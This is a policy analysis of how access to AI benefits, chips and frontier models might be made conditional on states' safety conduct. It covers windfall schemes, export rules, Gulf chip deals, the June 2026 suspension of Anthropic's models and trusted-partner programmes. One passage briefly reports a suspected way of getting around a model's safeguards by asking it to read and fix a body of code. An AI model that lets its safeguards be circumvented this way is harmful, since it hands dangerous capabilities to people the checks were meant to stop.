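Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies and exclude China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese anger at export controls and American fear of espionage. The defence is that this would leave China no worse off, since export controls already deny it advanced chips and the Secure Chips Agreement would let it earn access through inspection. But China would need to believe that offer, and the controls have mainly been meant to hold back its capabilities, a motive that would remain even if China passed an inspection.

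According to Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a system that excluded large parts of the world would struggle with verification and legitimacy, because inspectors need to see the places where the danger is and states are more likely to obey rules they helped write. The institute points out that nuclear safeguards were meant for rivals as well as friends. An allied agreement could still stop members from undercutting one another's safety rules, but it would leave Chinese data centres uninspected.

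The offer of chips will also lose value if China can manage without them. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, reports that Silicon Valley was shocked by how close the Chinese model Kimi K3 had come to the American frontier. It also reports that some people in Washington see the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched in Shanghai, as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. If the Shanghai organization begins offering good models or chips without requiring inspections, other countries will have less reason to accept American terms.

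*IAEA Solution* (2022) uses a mathematical model to study when a leader can trade some of its technology for a rival's restraint. It finds that such a trade works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A likely reason is that a rival close behind would gain little from the leader's help and has a good chance of winning the race, while a leader far ahead has little to fear and so little reason to share. If so, the United States would get a better bargain while China still wants American chips than after China has replaced them.

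### Calls for an agreement in November 2026

Martin and Kelly argue for US-China cooperation in a two-part Just Security essay, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) and *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026). Part I argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Restraint is much easier to justify when each government can detect cheating early enough to respond. A government might still choose to race if it expected its rival to cheat and a secret project could gain a decisive lead before inspectors found it.

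At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). States could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that states also needed common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

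Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres wants the framework to be globally inclusive, so an agency made up only of US allies would not satisfy him. His timetable is also far shorter than the years or decades Belfield expects. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis.

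Participants in the Barbados summit also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. They did not publicly propose making access depend on inspection. A pool would suit such a condition well because its operator could suspend a country's account without moving any chips.

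## Do windfall and benefit-sharing schemes set conditions, and should they?

A fund that shares out AI profits could stop paying a country that broke safety rules, just as the operator of a shared pool of chips could suspend that country's account. Most plans for such funds include no such penalty. They set obligations for the companies that pay in but none for the countries that receive the money. Plans for sharing models and computing set conditions more often, and supporters of benefit-sharing disagree about whether they should.

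### A promise that binds companies

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company would promise to give away part of any enormous profits it earned, signed long before such profits were a serious prospect. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) outlined the idea in *The Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it in a longer report with the same title. They count a company's yearly profits as a windfall once the total reaches about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They found no company that had ever earned that much.

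The company's obligation would rise in steps, like an income tax. The report offers these rates as an illustration:

| Part of yearly profits, measured against gross world product | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the report's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, slightly under 10% of its profits. Each rate applies only to the profits within its band, so the company always keeps more by earning more.

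Companies with profits below the windfall level would owe very little under the clause. In a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly its present size, a company with annual profits of $300 billion would owe $1.8 billion, or 0.6%.

A company can promise to share a windfall at a low expected cost if the windfall is distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, at which point it would owe $488 billion a year. They valued that promise at about $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. Their legal argument also depends on this low cost. American directors must act in their company's interests, and a court would judge the promise by its expected cost at signing, as it does with stock options. Both arguments weaken as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance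 were 20%, the same promise would cost about $13 billion.

The company would owe the money to a distributor, which would spend it or pass it on. O'Keefe and colleagues want distributors to use the money effectively, account for their decisions, have public legitimacy and keep the companies' support. They leave open whether states should get equal shares, whether shares should depend on population, and whether poorer states should get more. None of these criteria concerns a receiving state's conduct, so a government could turn away inspectors and secretly train a dangerous model without disqualifying its people from a share.

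O'Keefe and colleagues do hope for some gain in security. They answer the objection that governments should simply tax the windfall by arguing that the clause could send money abroad more easily than most taxes do, which might reduce hostile competition for the benefits of AI. But an unconditional payment gives a state no direct reason to hold back. In the ten-state example, such a payment worth 4 units would add 4 to a state's result whether it enforced the rule or shirked, so shirking would still be better by 2.

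### From profits to shares

Researchers have since moved away from the original clause. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova calls it "likely insufficient" because companies can delay reaching the threshold by shifting, hiding or reinvesting their profits. A company can also abandon a looser promise before it has to pay anything. OpenAI, for example, capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, then removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

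Yelizarova considers several other sources of money. Shares in AI companies would give a fund a legal claim that is harder to evade than a pledge of profits, but somebody would have to guess early which companies would prosper. Governments could tax AI-driven gains and send part of the revenue to an international fund. AI developers could also require businesses that automate many jobs to pay into a global fund, and cut off AI access for those that refused. This would make a benefit conditional, but the condition would apply to businesses rather than states.

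The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund in which everyone on earth would own a share. The first payments would go to the most economically vulnerable. In late 2024 the institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, was turning the project into a separate organisation.

Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Trust, argues for a global dividend that each person would receive as a right. Two American funds show how strong or weak such a right can be. Alaska typically pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, but the state can reduce or pause the payments in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays out $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from a fund built on casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments. If a global dividend had similar protection, people would keep receiving it even if their government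 expelled AI inspectors.

The Trust now spends much of its effort helping governments prepare. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a "policy accelerator", and Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* guides policymakers through possible responses to economic disruption. In July 2026 the Trust helped bring 46 leaders from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington to plan for two economic futures, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*.

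AI companies have begun to offer shares. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders agreed. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with $50 billion. If the company's value then reached $1.5 trillion, the fund could own 7%, worth $105 billion. Like the Windfall Clause, the fund would receive a larger share as the company grew, but it would start much sooner.

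Anthropic's fund would also be easier for the company to control, because Anthropic will own it outright. Under the Windfall Clause, the distributor could hold a company to its contract. Anthropic's fund might give to charities or pay "specific populations", which the company has not named. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), sees the announcement as more a statement of intentions than an act. Anthropic has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months.

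OpenAI's main proposal, made in April 2026, is a national Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and pay the returns directly to people. By July the company had offered the US government between 1% and 5% of its shares to start such a fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Sam Altman wanted the other leading companies to give 5% as well.

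A U.S. Senate bill from Bernie Sanders states that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but it would create an American fund. Hornstein reported in October, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, that some pension plans would profit from the AI boom first, as these ideas for a public stake had not yet been carried out.

Setting aside shares is also different from giving money away. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those grants equal about 0.025% of its holdings, although it has since committed $1 billion.

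None of these announcements offers a foreign state a share in return for good conduct. Forethought's plan is unusual in using profits to reward good conduct, as it would give equity to states in good standing.

### Why share, and on what terms?

Whether conditions make sense depends on the purpose of sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), identifies three motives.

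The first reason for sharing is economic growth, especially in poorer countries that lack computers and reliable internet access, and whose workers may lose their cost advantage to automation. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its people's needs. The third is geopolitical, since a state with frontier AI may share it to win allies, spread safety standards, strengthen defences against cross-border dangers, or persuade others not to race.

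A donor could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or revenue from those systems. Money lets the recipient choose what it needs most, but may do little to help it build its own AI. Resources such as computing and training do more for self-determination but carry more risk that dangerous capabilities will spread. Access to finished systems is often the easiest to arrange, though it can leave a country dependent on the supplier.

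Conditions matter most when states share benefits for geopolitical reasons. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could require others to take part in international safety agreements in exchange for access to AI benefits. This would discourage governments from ignoring common standards while others bear the burden of following them. A frontier state might also expect diplomatic support, certain security practices, or help in keeping AI resources away from its rivals.

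The same conditions could defeat the second motive. A supplier might forbid a country from developing competing models, or require it to use only the supplier's cloud services. Dennis and colleagues warn that such terms could prevent a country from ever building independent capabilities. They cite the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty, in which many technology transfers came with restrictive intellectual property terms that made it harder for recipients to adapt green technology to local needs.

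In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in December 2025, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues try to combine wide access with safety. Their framework combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology with help in building skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. They define benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety", and set out what countries of the Global Majority (broadly Africa, Asia and Latin America) would need to have in place beforehand.

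A safety condition can apply to the technology or to the state receiving it. If a model could help make biological weapons, a giver might withhold it from every state, regardless of conduct, or release it only to states that accept inspection. A readiness condition concerns whether a state can use the technology. A country without enough electricity for a data centre has done nothing wrong, and the remedy is to help it build a power supply. A framework that treated all three conditions alike could punish countries for being poor.

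### Benefits as payment

*Sharing the AI Windfall* makes the most direct case for conditions, treating benefits as something the US government could trade for security commitments. It also supports sharing for the sake of equality, but focuses on bargains that would benefit both sides. It cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent, under which American aid rebuilt western Europe after the Second World War and strengthened American alliances and markets.

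It suggests, for example, that the United States could give allies monitored access to its best private models if they took steps at home to stop the spread of AI weapons. It could offer a rival narrow AI tools useful mainly for defence, and ask it to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal model weights. Taiwan and other states in the chip supply chain might receive money and more American protection in return for secure supplies and stricter export controls.

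These commitments are burdensome, and a state has little reason to accept them if it will receive the benefit anyway. A trade also lets the giver adjust what it offers. It could share a model built for one purpose, a general model one to three generations old, or a newer model that runs slowly and refuses certain requests. Providing access through an API would also let it monitor use. These options would let the giver respond to a small breach by slowing a country's access instead of cutting it off.

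Ordinary benefits may not be enough to secure a very large concession. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, which would significantly change the balance of power between giver and recipient. If the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, China might worry that the United States would later break its promise and leave it with almost nothing. The United States might then have to share military technology or control over its most advanced models. Either would be much more dangerous than ordinary benefits in the hands of a state that later cheated.

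The recipient also needs reasons to trust the giver. The two sides could take small, reversible steps, with China pausing a project rather than dismantling it so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. They could also have a third party hold valuable assets in escrow until both had complied. But *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that these measures might fail late in AI development, if the leading state became so powerful that it could break almost any agreement with little consequence. This seriously weakens the case for payment, because a recipient might have to give up its own programme years before the largest benefits arrived, and by then it would have the least power to insist on them.

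Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing technology could even encourage a race, because it might bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to think it could win. They therefore suggest monitoring whether recipients develop AI safely. This argument supports conditions on technology more than conditions on cash, although a government could spend cash on chips.

| Scheme | What it would share | Duty of the receiving state |
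|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Company profits | None |
| Windfall Trust and global dividend | Income from a common fund | None; each person would hold the claim |
| Anthropic's fund | Value of company shares | None announced |
| OpenAI's proposed US fund | Returns on investments | None, but the money is for Americans |
| GovAI's safety-agreement option | AI benefits in general | Take part in international safety agreements |
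| Oxford framework | Economic gains, technology and skills | Sharing takes place "under conditions of safety" |
| *Sharing the AI Windfall* | Money, model access, protection, a voice in decisions | Varies by bargain: stop high-risk development, refrain from theft, tighten export controls |

### Why should the poor have to earn it?

People who see benefits as a matter of justice reject the idea that they are given in return for something. Yelizarova writes that a global dividend "isn't about charity", because AI companies have built their systems on public data, shared infrastructure and centuries of accumulated knowledge. If everyone helped to create the wealth, everyone has a claim on part of it. A farmer in Malawi would keep that claim even if Malawi's government refused an inspection, just as a shareholder keeps a dividend however their country votes at the United Nations.

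Need is another reason not to attach conditions to payments. A worker who has lost a job to automation needs an income whether or not the government keeps its agreements, and cutting off the payment would hurt the worker more than the officials who broke them. In many countries, workers could not vote those officials out.

Conditions could also cause the same grievances as nuclear aid. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set specific duties that inspectors could check, but its promise of cooperation was vague, and many poorer countries feel let down by the help they received. Dennis and colleagues cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered peaceful nuclear technology, as a possible model for an AI bargain. A government that remembers being disappointed by nuclear aid may want the benefits in writing before it lets inspectors into a data centre.

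Sharing benefits also creates a risk of coercion. Once hospitals and tax offices depend on a foreign model, its supplier can add demands unrelated to safety. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier state might welcome this influence. They also warn that a country that has planned around promised benefits could be worse off after losing them than if it had never received them.

Finally, a state that dislikes the conditions may be able to get access elsewhere. China names shared benefits as a principle of its AI diplomacy, and a state can use a free model without promising anything. Clare, Manning and Dennis note in their summary of the GovAI report that users in over 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. In the ten-state example, if a rival offered access worth 3 units with no duties, the consortium's conditional offer would be worth only 1 unit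 more, and the state would shirk.

Competition from rival offers weakens conditions on money less than conditions on AI access. A country that already has a good AI model gains little from a second one, but it would value a second billion dollars nearly as much as the first. A state could therefore take a rival's money and still have a reason to meet the consortium's conditions for more.

The argument from fairness is strongest for payments to individuals. It is much weaker for the newest models or large amounts of computing power, because a government could use these to harm people in other countries, for example by making a biological weapon, and those people also have a claim to fair treatment. Many poor states have no large data centres, so a promise not to train frontier models would require no sacrifice from them and make nobody much safer. A more useful promise might be to stop smugglers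 from sending chips through their ports. Rich states could pay directly for the customs officers and other expenses, without making anyone's basic income depend on the promise.

### A minimum for everyone and extras for some

A compromise would give every country a basic share without conditions and reserve further benefits for states that accept duties. The minimum could include cash for the poorest people, digital infrastructure, and tools for spotting epidemics or repairing software. Some of these would also protect the giver. The United States already shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, because a collision could endanger every country's satellites. Withholding an epidemic warning system from a country because it had failed an inspection would similarly put the giver at risk.

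The $488 billion a year in the Windfall Clause example would come to about $49 per person if divided among ten billion people. If it went only to the nearly 700 million people now living in extreme poverty, each would get about $700, which could roughly double the income of someone living on two dollars a day. If half went to them and half to 150 states that complied with a safety agreement, each poor person would get about $350 and each state an average of about $1.6 billion.

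A payment of $1.6 billion would matter a great deal to a small, poor country but would hardly influence the United States, China or a rich Gulf state with large data centres. The states most able to build dangerous AI are the least likely to change their plans for money, so the conditional benefits would have to include things they could not easily buy, such as the newest models, chips or a say in how others develop AI.

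The ten-state example also limits how generous the minimum can be. With 4 units available for each state, a consortium could give 1.5 unconditionally and offer 2.5 for enforcing the rule, which is more than the 2 a state needs. If it gave 2.5 unconditionally, the remaining 1.5 would be too little. Sharing models adds a further difficulty, because a basic model that does most jobs well makes a better one less valuable. A consortium could reduce this problem by including models a generation or two old in the minimum and reserving the newest for states that keep the rules.

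A secure minimum might make the duties easier to accept. A government that knew its hospitals would keep working after a dispute would risk less by signing, and a supplier would have less power to blackmail it. The supplier would need to make the minimum hard to take back, because one that Washington could cancel by order would offer little protection. The supplier could hand over the weights of older models that experts judged safe to release, or place money in a fund that no single state controlled. But if a global dividend supported a country's poor, its government could cut welfare spending and put the savings into a secret AI project.

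The case for conditions would be much stronger with evidence that governments that had to earn a benefit changed their behaviour more than similar governments that received it freely. A high rate of compliance among members would not show this, since states that already meant to obey the rules are the most likely to join. It would also matter whether givers restored benefits promptly once a state complied, because a state that expects the punishment to continue has little reason to correct a breach.

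The case against conditions would be stronger if recipients regularly left for suppliers that demanded less, or if givers used safety conditions to win contracts and diplomatic votes. Evidence that payments reached poor people even under uncooperative governments would favour an unconditional dividend. The compromise depends on whether states guaranteed the minimum will still admit inspectors to get the rest.

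## What conditions do governments put on frontier access now?

In January 2025 the US government published a rule that gave most countries a quota of AI chips and offered a larger one to those that signed an agreement with Washington. It dropped the rule four months later and has since decided most questions of access case by case. China has launched an organisation that it invites every country to join. Current practice is much vaguer than the more detailed proposals, which set out in advance what a state must do, what it will get and how it could lose it.

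### Chip quotas for most of the world

The AI Diffusion Rule, one of the last acts of Joe Biden's administration, covered sales of advanced AI chips and storage of the most advanced model weights in every country. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the rule divided the world into three groups. A few close allies could buy chips with almost no restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, still could buy none. All other countries could buy chips up to certain limits. The rule measured these limits in H100s, so a faster chip used up more of the limit.

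| Buyer | Limit in a middle-group country |
|---|---|
| One company, without a licence | About 1,700 H100s a year |
| The whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 H100s |
| The whole country, after signing an agreement with the US government | 100,000 H100s |
| A major cloud provider with trusted status | 7% of its AI computing power in any one country, and 25% of its AI chips in the whole group |

Data centre companies could exceed a country's quota only if they met strict security standards and followed extensive reporting rules. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. A trusted cloud provider with a million identical chips could have put 70,000 of them in one middle-group country. Even trusted companies could not build the largest data centres in much of the world.

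The rule resembled the compromise that guarantees every country a minimum and reserves extras for states that accept duties. Its minimum of 50,000 H100s was generous. Running at 40% of full speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days, and Belfield's plan would make developers notify their governments of runs that large. A country that signed an agreement and adopted American technology protections could have doubled its quota and halved that time. Most countries had little need for the extra chips, so the offer gave Washington little influence over them. It gave Washington more influence over India, which Carnegie expected to reach the basic quota quickly.

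The limits also had a loophole that would have let thirty shell companies buy 1,700 chips each, or 51,000 in total, in a year without a licence. The middle group included Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, and the rule did not mention any way for a country to move from it to the favoured group. Carnegie recommended telling governments that they could move up, but not exactly how, so that Washington could still bargain.

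Companies would have had to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would stifle American innovation, burden companies with new requirements and harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. India and Israel had already complained about their exclusion from the favoured group. The rule ended before anyone could learn whether countries would accept duties in return for more chips.

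### Deals with the Gulf states

The administration promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, but the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* found it unclear what form the replacement would take or when it would arrive. One possibility was a series of deals with individual countries. Carnegie had warned that the State and Commerce departments lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of these at once. It also feared that Washington might agree to chip sales in return for too little, such as larger purchases of American soybeans.

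The Gulf states were an early test. In 2023 the United States began restricting chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly because it feared the chips would end up in China. The Biden administration spent months helping to broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, but never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government.

President Trump announced an AI partnership with the Emirates in May 2025, the month of the repeal. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to better protect American technology from diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in their own country. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is more than twice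 as fast as an H100, so a full order by either company would have exceeded a middle-group country's basic quota under the old rule.

These deals have real conditions, but they are negotiated favours. The protections against diversion resemble a duty in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, while the promised investment has nothing to do with safety. Another country that wanted the same chips could not know the conditions in advance, because Washington might ask it for something quite different. Carnegie, for example, had suggested requiring the Gulf states to give up their investments in China's AI and chip industries. As in Belfield's plan, the main penalty for breaking a promise would be losing later orders.

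### Eighteen days without two models

The US government can cut off access to a model much faster than access to chips. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone.

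Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed someone had shown the government how to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

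This account comes from a company with a great deal to lose, but others also criticised the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary because the government relied on neither formal tests nor agreed thresholds for what makes a model too dangerous. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, strongly objects to the administration's secrecy but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

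The legal basis was also uncertain. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls this a strained way to control a model, partly because the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release of technology. Putting the models in an official category of controlled goods would have been clearer. The Diffusion Rule would have created a category for model weights, but the administration had repealed it.

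On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos again (Cyber Security News, 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can restore the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

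The order showed that a government can take back access to a model within hours, whereas CERN needed 33 months to end its cooperation with Russia. But it was a poor way to discipline a particular state. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their computer systems. They lost the model because of a concern about Anthropic's safeguards, and only Anthropic could make the commitments that brought it back. A foreign government that wants to avoid another shutdown has no list of duties to follow. Even if it had one, it could still lose access because the company had broken a promise or Washington thought circumstances had changed.

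### What the G7 and NATO allies wanted

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in France three days after the shutdown. According to diplomats quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, the leaders' representatives talked mainly with US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. They had not settled who the partners would be, and one diplomat said they could be either countries or companies.

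Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the other leaders and the heads of the AI companies that sharing was in everyone's interest because Europeans and Americans already use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). A weakness in a European bank could therefore hurt American ones. This is a good argument for sharing tools that find such weaknesses, but it gives the United States no particular reason to make access conditional on inspections or export controls.

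The leaders discussed the access scheme, but what they agreed to did not give any member a right to use a model. The G7's *Leaders statement for a more balanced, durable, resilient growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bank governors to study the opportunities and risks of AI further, and asks the group's cyber experts to share more information. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported a promise of closer cooperation alongside talks about the scheme.

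The same dispute continued before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European allies wanted Mythos for cyber defence, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could even evaluate it. American policy had also changed direction several times, from export controls to wider access for allies through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected users of Mythos. Stanciuc expected the official summit to barely mention the subject. The allies' difficulty in getting a defensive tool shows that even a mutual defence pact does not guarantee access.

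Even Britain's position was insecure, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Under a request made in September 2026, US agencies would test new models before the institute did. Britain could still receive the models, but its testers might have less time before a release, and the US government might already have decided who could use them.

### Who picks the trusted partners?

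American companies also depend on the US government's approval. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework under which developers can give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order calls the framework voluntary and says it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and it told the government who they were. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to a licensing system, because a company that has watched the government shut off a competitor's models cannot easily refuse a request.

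Anthropic and OpenAI previously decided who could join Project Glasswing and Daybreak, respectively. By mid-July the Trump administration was choosing the partners itself, according to two people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) also describes government control of the partner lists, but it relies on CNBC's sources, so it is not independent evidence.

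The administration completed its framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were eager to become trusted partners but that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' critique.

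Keeping the tests for access secret may improve security, since a published list could help people find ways around them. But it also makes access nearly useless as a reward for good conduct. If France wanted to qualify as a trusted partner, it would not know whether to tighten its export controls, improve the security of its data centres or buy more American goods. It also could not show that Washington had treated it unfairly. The Center for American Progress raises the same problem within the United States, where a president could secretly give new models to one political party before an election and deny them to the other.

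### Pax Silica

The United States has also built a coalition called Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 with a declaration on secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, described it as an economic security coalition. Accounts differ on how many countries founded it. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven signatories, while Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, refers to eight founders.

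The US-led Pax Silica pact has grown quickly. Qatar and the Emirates joined in January 2026, and India signed on 20 February. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) presented India's signature as a sign that India and the US were repairing relations after a difficult year. Digital Policy Alert reports that ten more countries signed on 25 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the same day that the Commission had signed for the EU.

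The declaration commits members to little, either in sharing technology or in restricting it. In the version reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, members "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. They also recognise the importance of coordinating how they enforce their policies to keep sensitive technology away from "countries or entities of concern". A member could deny its partners every chip and model and still claim that it had endeavored to provide access. It could also sell chips to a country that the others distrust without breaking a specific rule.

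A copy on the Lithuanian government's website is milder still. It refers to cooperation on enforcement instead of coordination, and it omits the mention of countries and entities of concern. It also uses the term "overcapacity" instead of "state-backed overcapacity", a common criticism of China. The softer wording probably makes it easier for countries that trade heavily with China to sign, but it also weakens the duty that would matter most to a chip agreement.

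On 15 November 2026, ten members signed another document, the San Francisco Declaration. It aims to protect sensitive technology, which it defines to include software, materials, knowledge and production methods, from illicit transfer and unauthorised access. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups, on subjects such as secure production and the use of AI in important industries. The declaration imposes no trade bans or treaty-like legal obligations. Any specific measures will depend on later decisions by each country.

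*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and Britain. Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important chokepoints in the chip supply chain, are not among them. Both have their own export controls, so their absence doesn't open the market to smugglers. But the coalition would need both countries if it wanted to turn its principles into a binding agreement on chips.

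The United States regarded the United Arab Emirates as a smuggling risk in 2023, but the country has now signed a declaration against illicit transfers. This change may reflect better controls, or the value of Gulf money and electricity to the United States. There is no published standard for joining, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

### China's open invitation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 17 June 2026, as the G7 summit ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, announced that the country was speeding up the organisation's creation and invited all countries to join. The organisation has since launched in Shanghai. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Wang's invitation with the G7's talks about trusted partners. China also offers cheap or free models.

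Many governments are likely to find the offer attractive. Before a UN meeting on AI governance in the summer of 2026, organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government that mainly wants trained staff and working models will prefer a supplier that asks for little in return.

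An organisation open to everyone cannot use admission as a reward, and it gains no leverage over a country by offering free models with downloadable weights. China would have more influence if it reserved newer models, training programmes or computing power for members that accepted obligations. It might use that influence to promote safety, but it could also ask for diplomatic support or purchases of Chinese equipment.

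### Has any state lost access for shirking?

| Arrangement | What it asks | What access depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule (repealed) | Security and reporting from companies; an agreement from states that want a larger quota | Published limits, with extra chips by negotiation |
| Gulf chip deals | Protection against diversion, reporting, and investment in the United States | A negotiated favour |
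| Fable and Mythos since 30 June 2026 | Security work, cooperation and reporting from Anthropic | The US government's discretion |
| G7 scheme for trusted partners (only discussed in June 2026) | Not settled | Not settled |
| White House partner programme | Not published | The US government's discretion |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supply chains and the protection of technology | Negotiation, since members promise only to try to share |
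| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to all countries | What China and other members choose to share |

The June shutdown took two models away from every foreign state at once, but not because any of them had failed to do its part. The Diffusion Rule ended before it could be used to punish anyone, and the Pax Silica declarations contain no legal obligations that a country could lose its place for breaking. The closest match to the conditional benefits in the proposals is the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, in which the department lists commitments and threatens to restore the controls if the company breaks them. However, the department judges the company's compliance itself and can act for other reasons.

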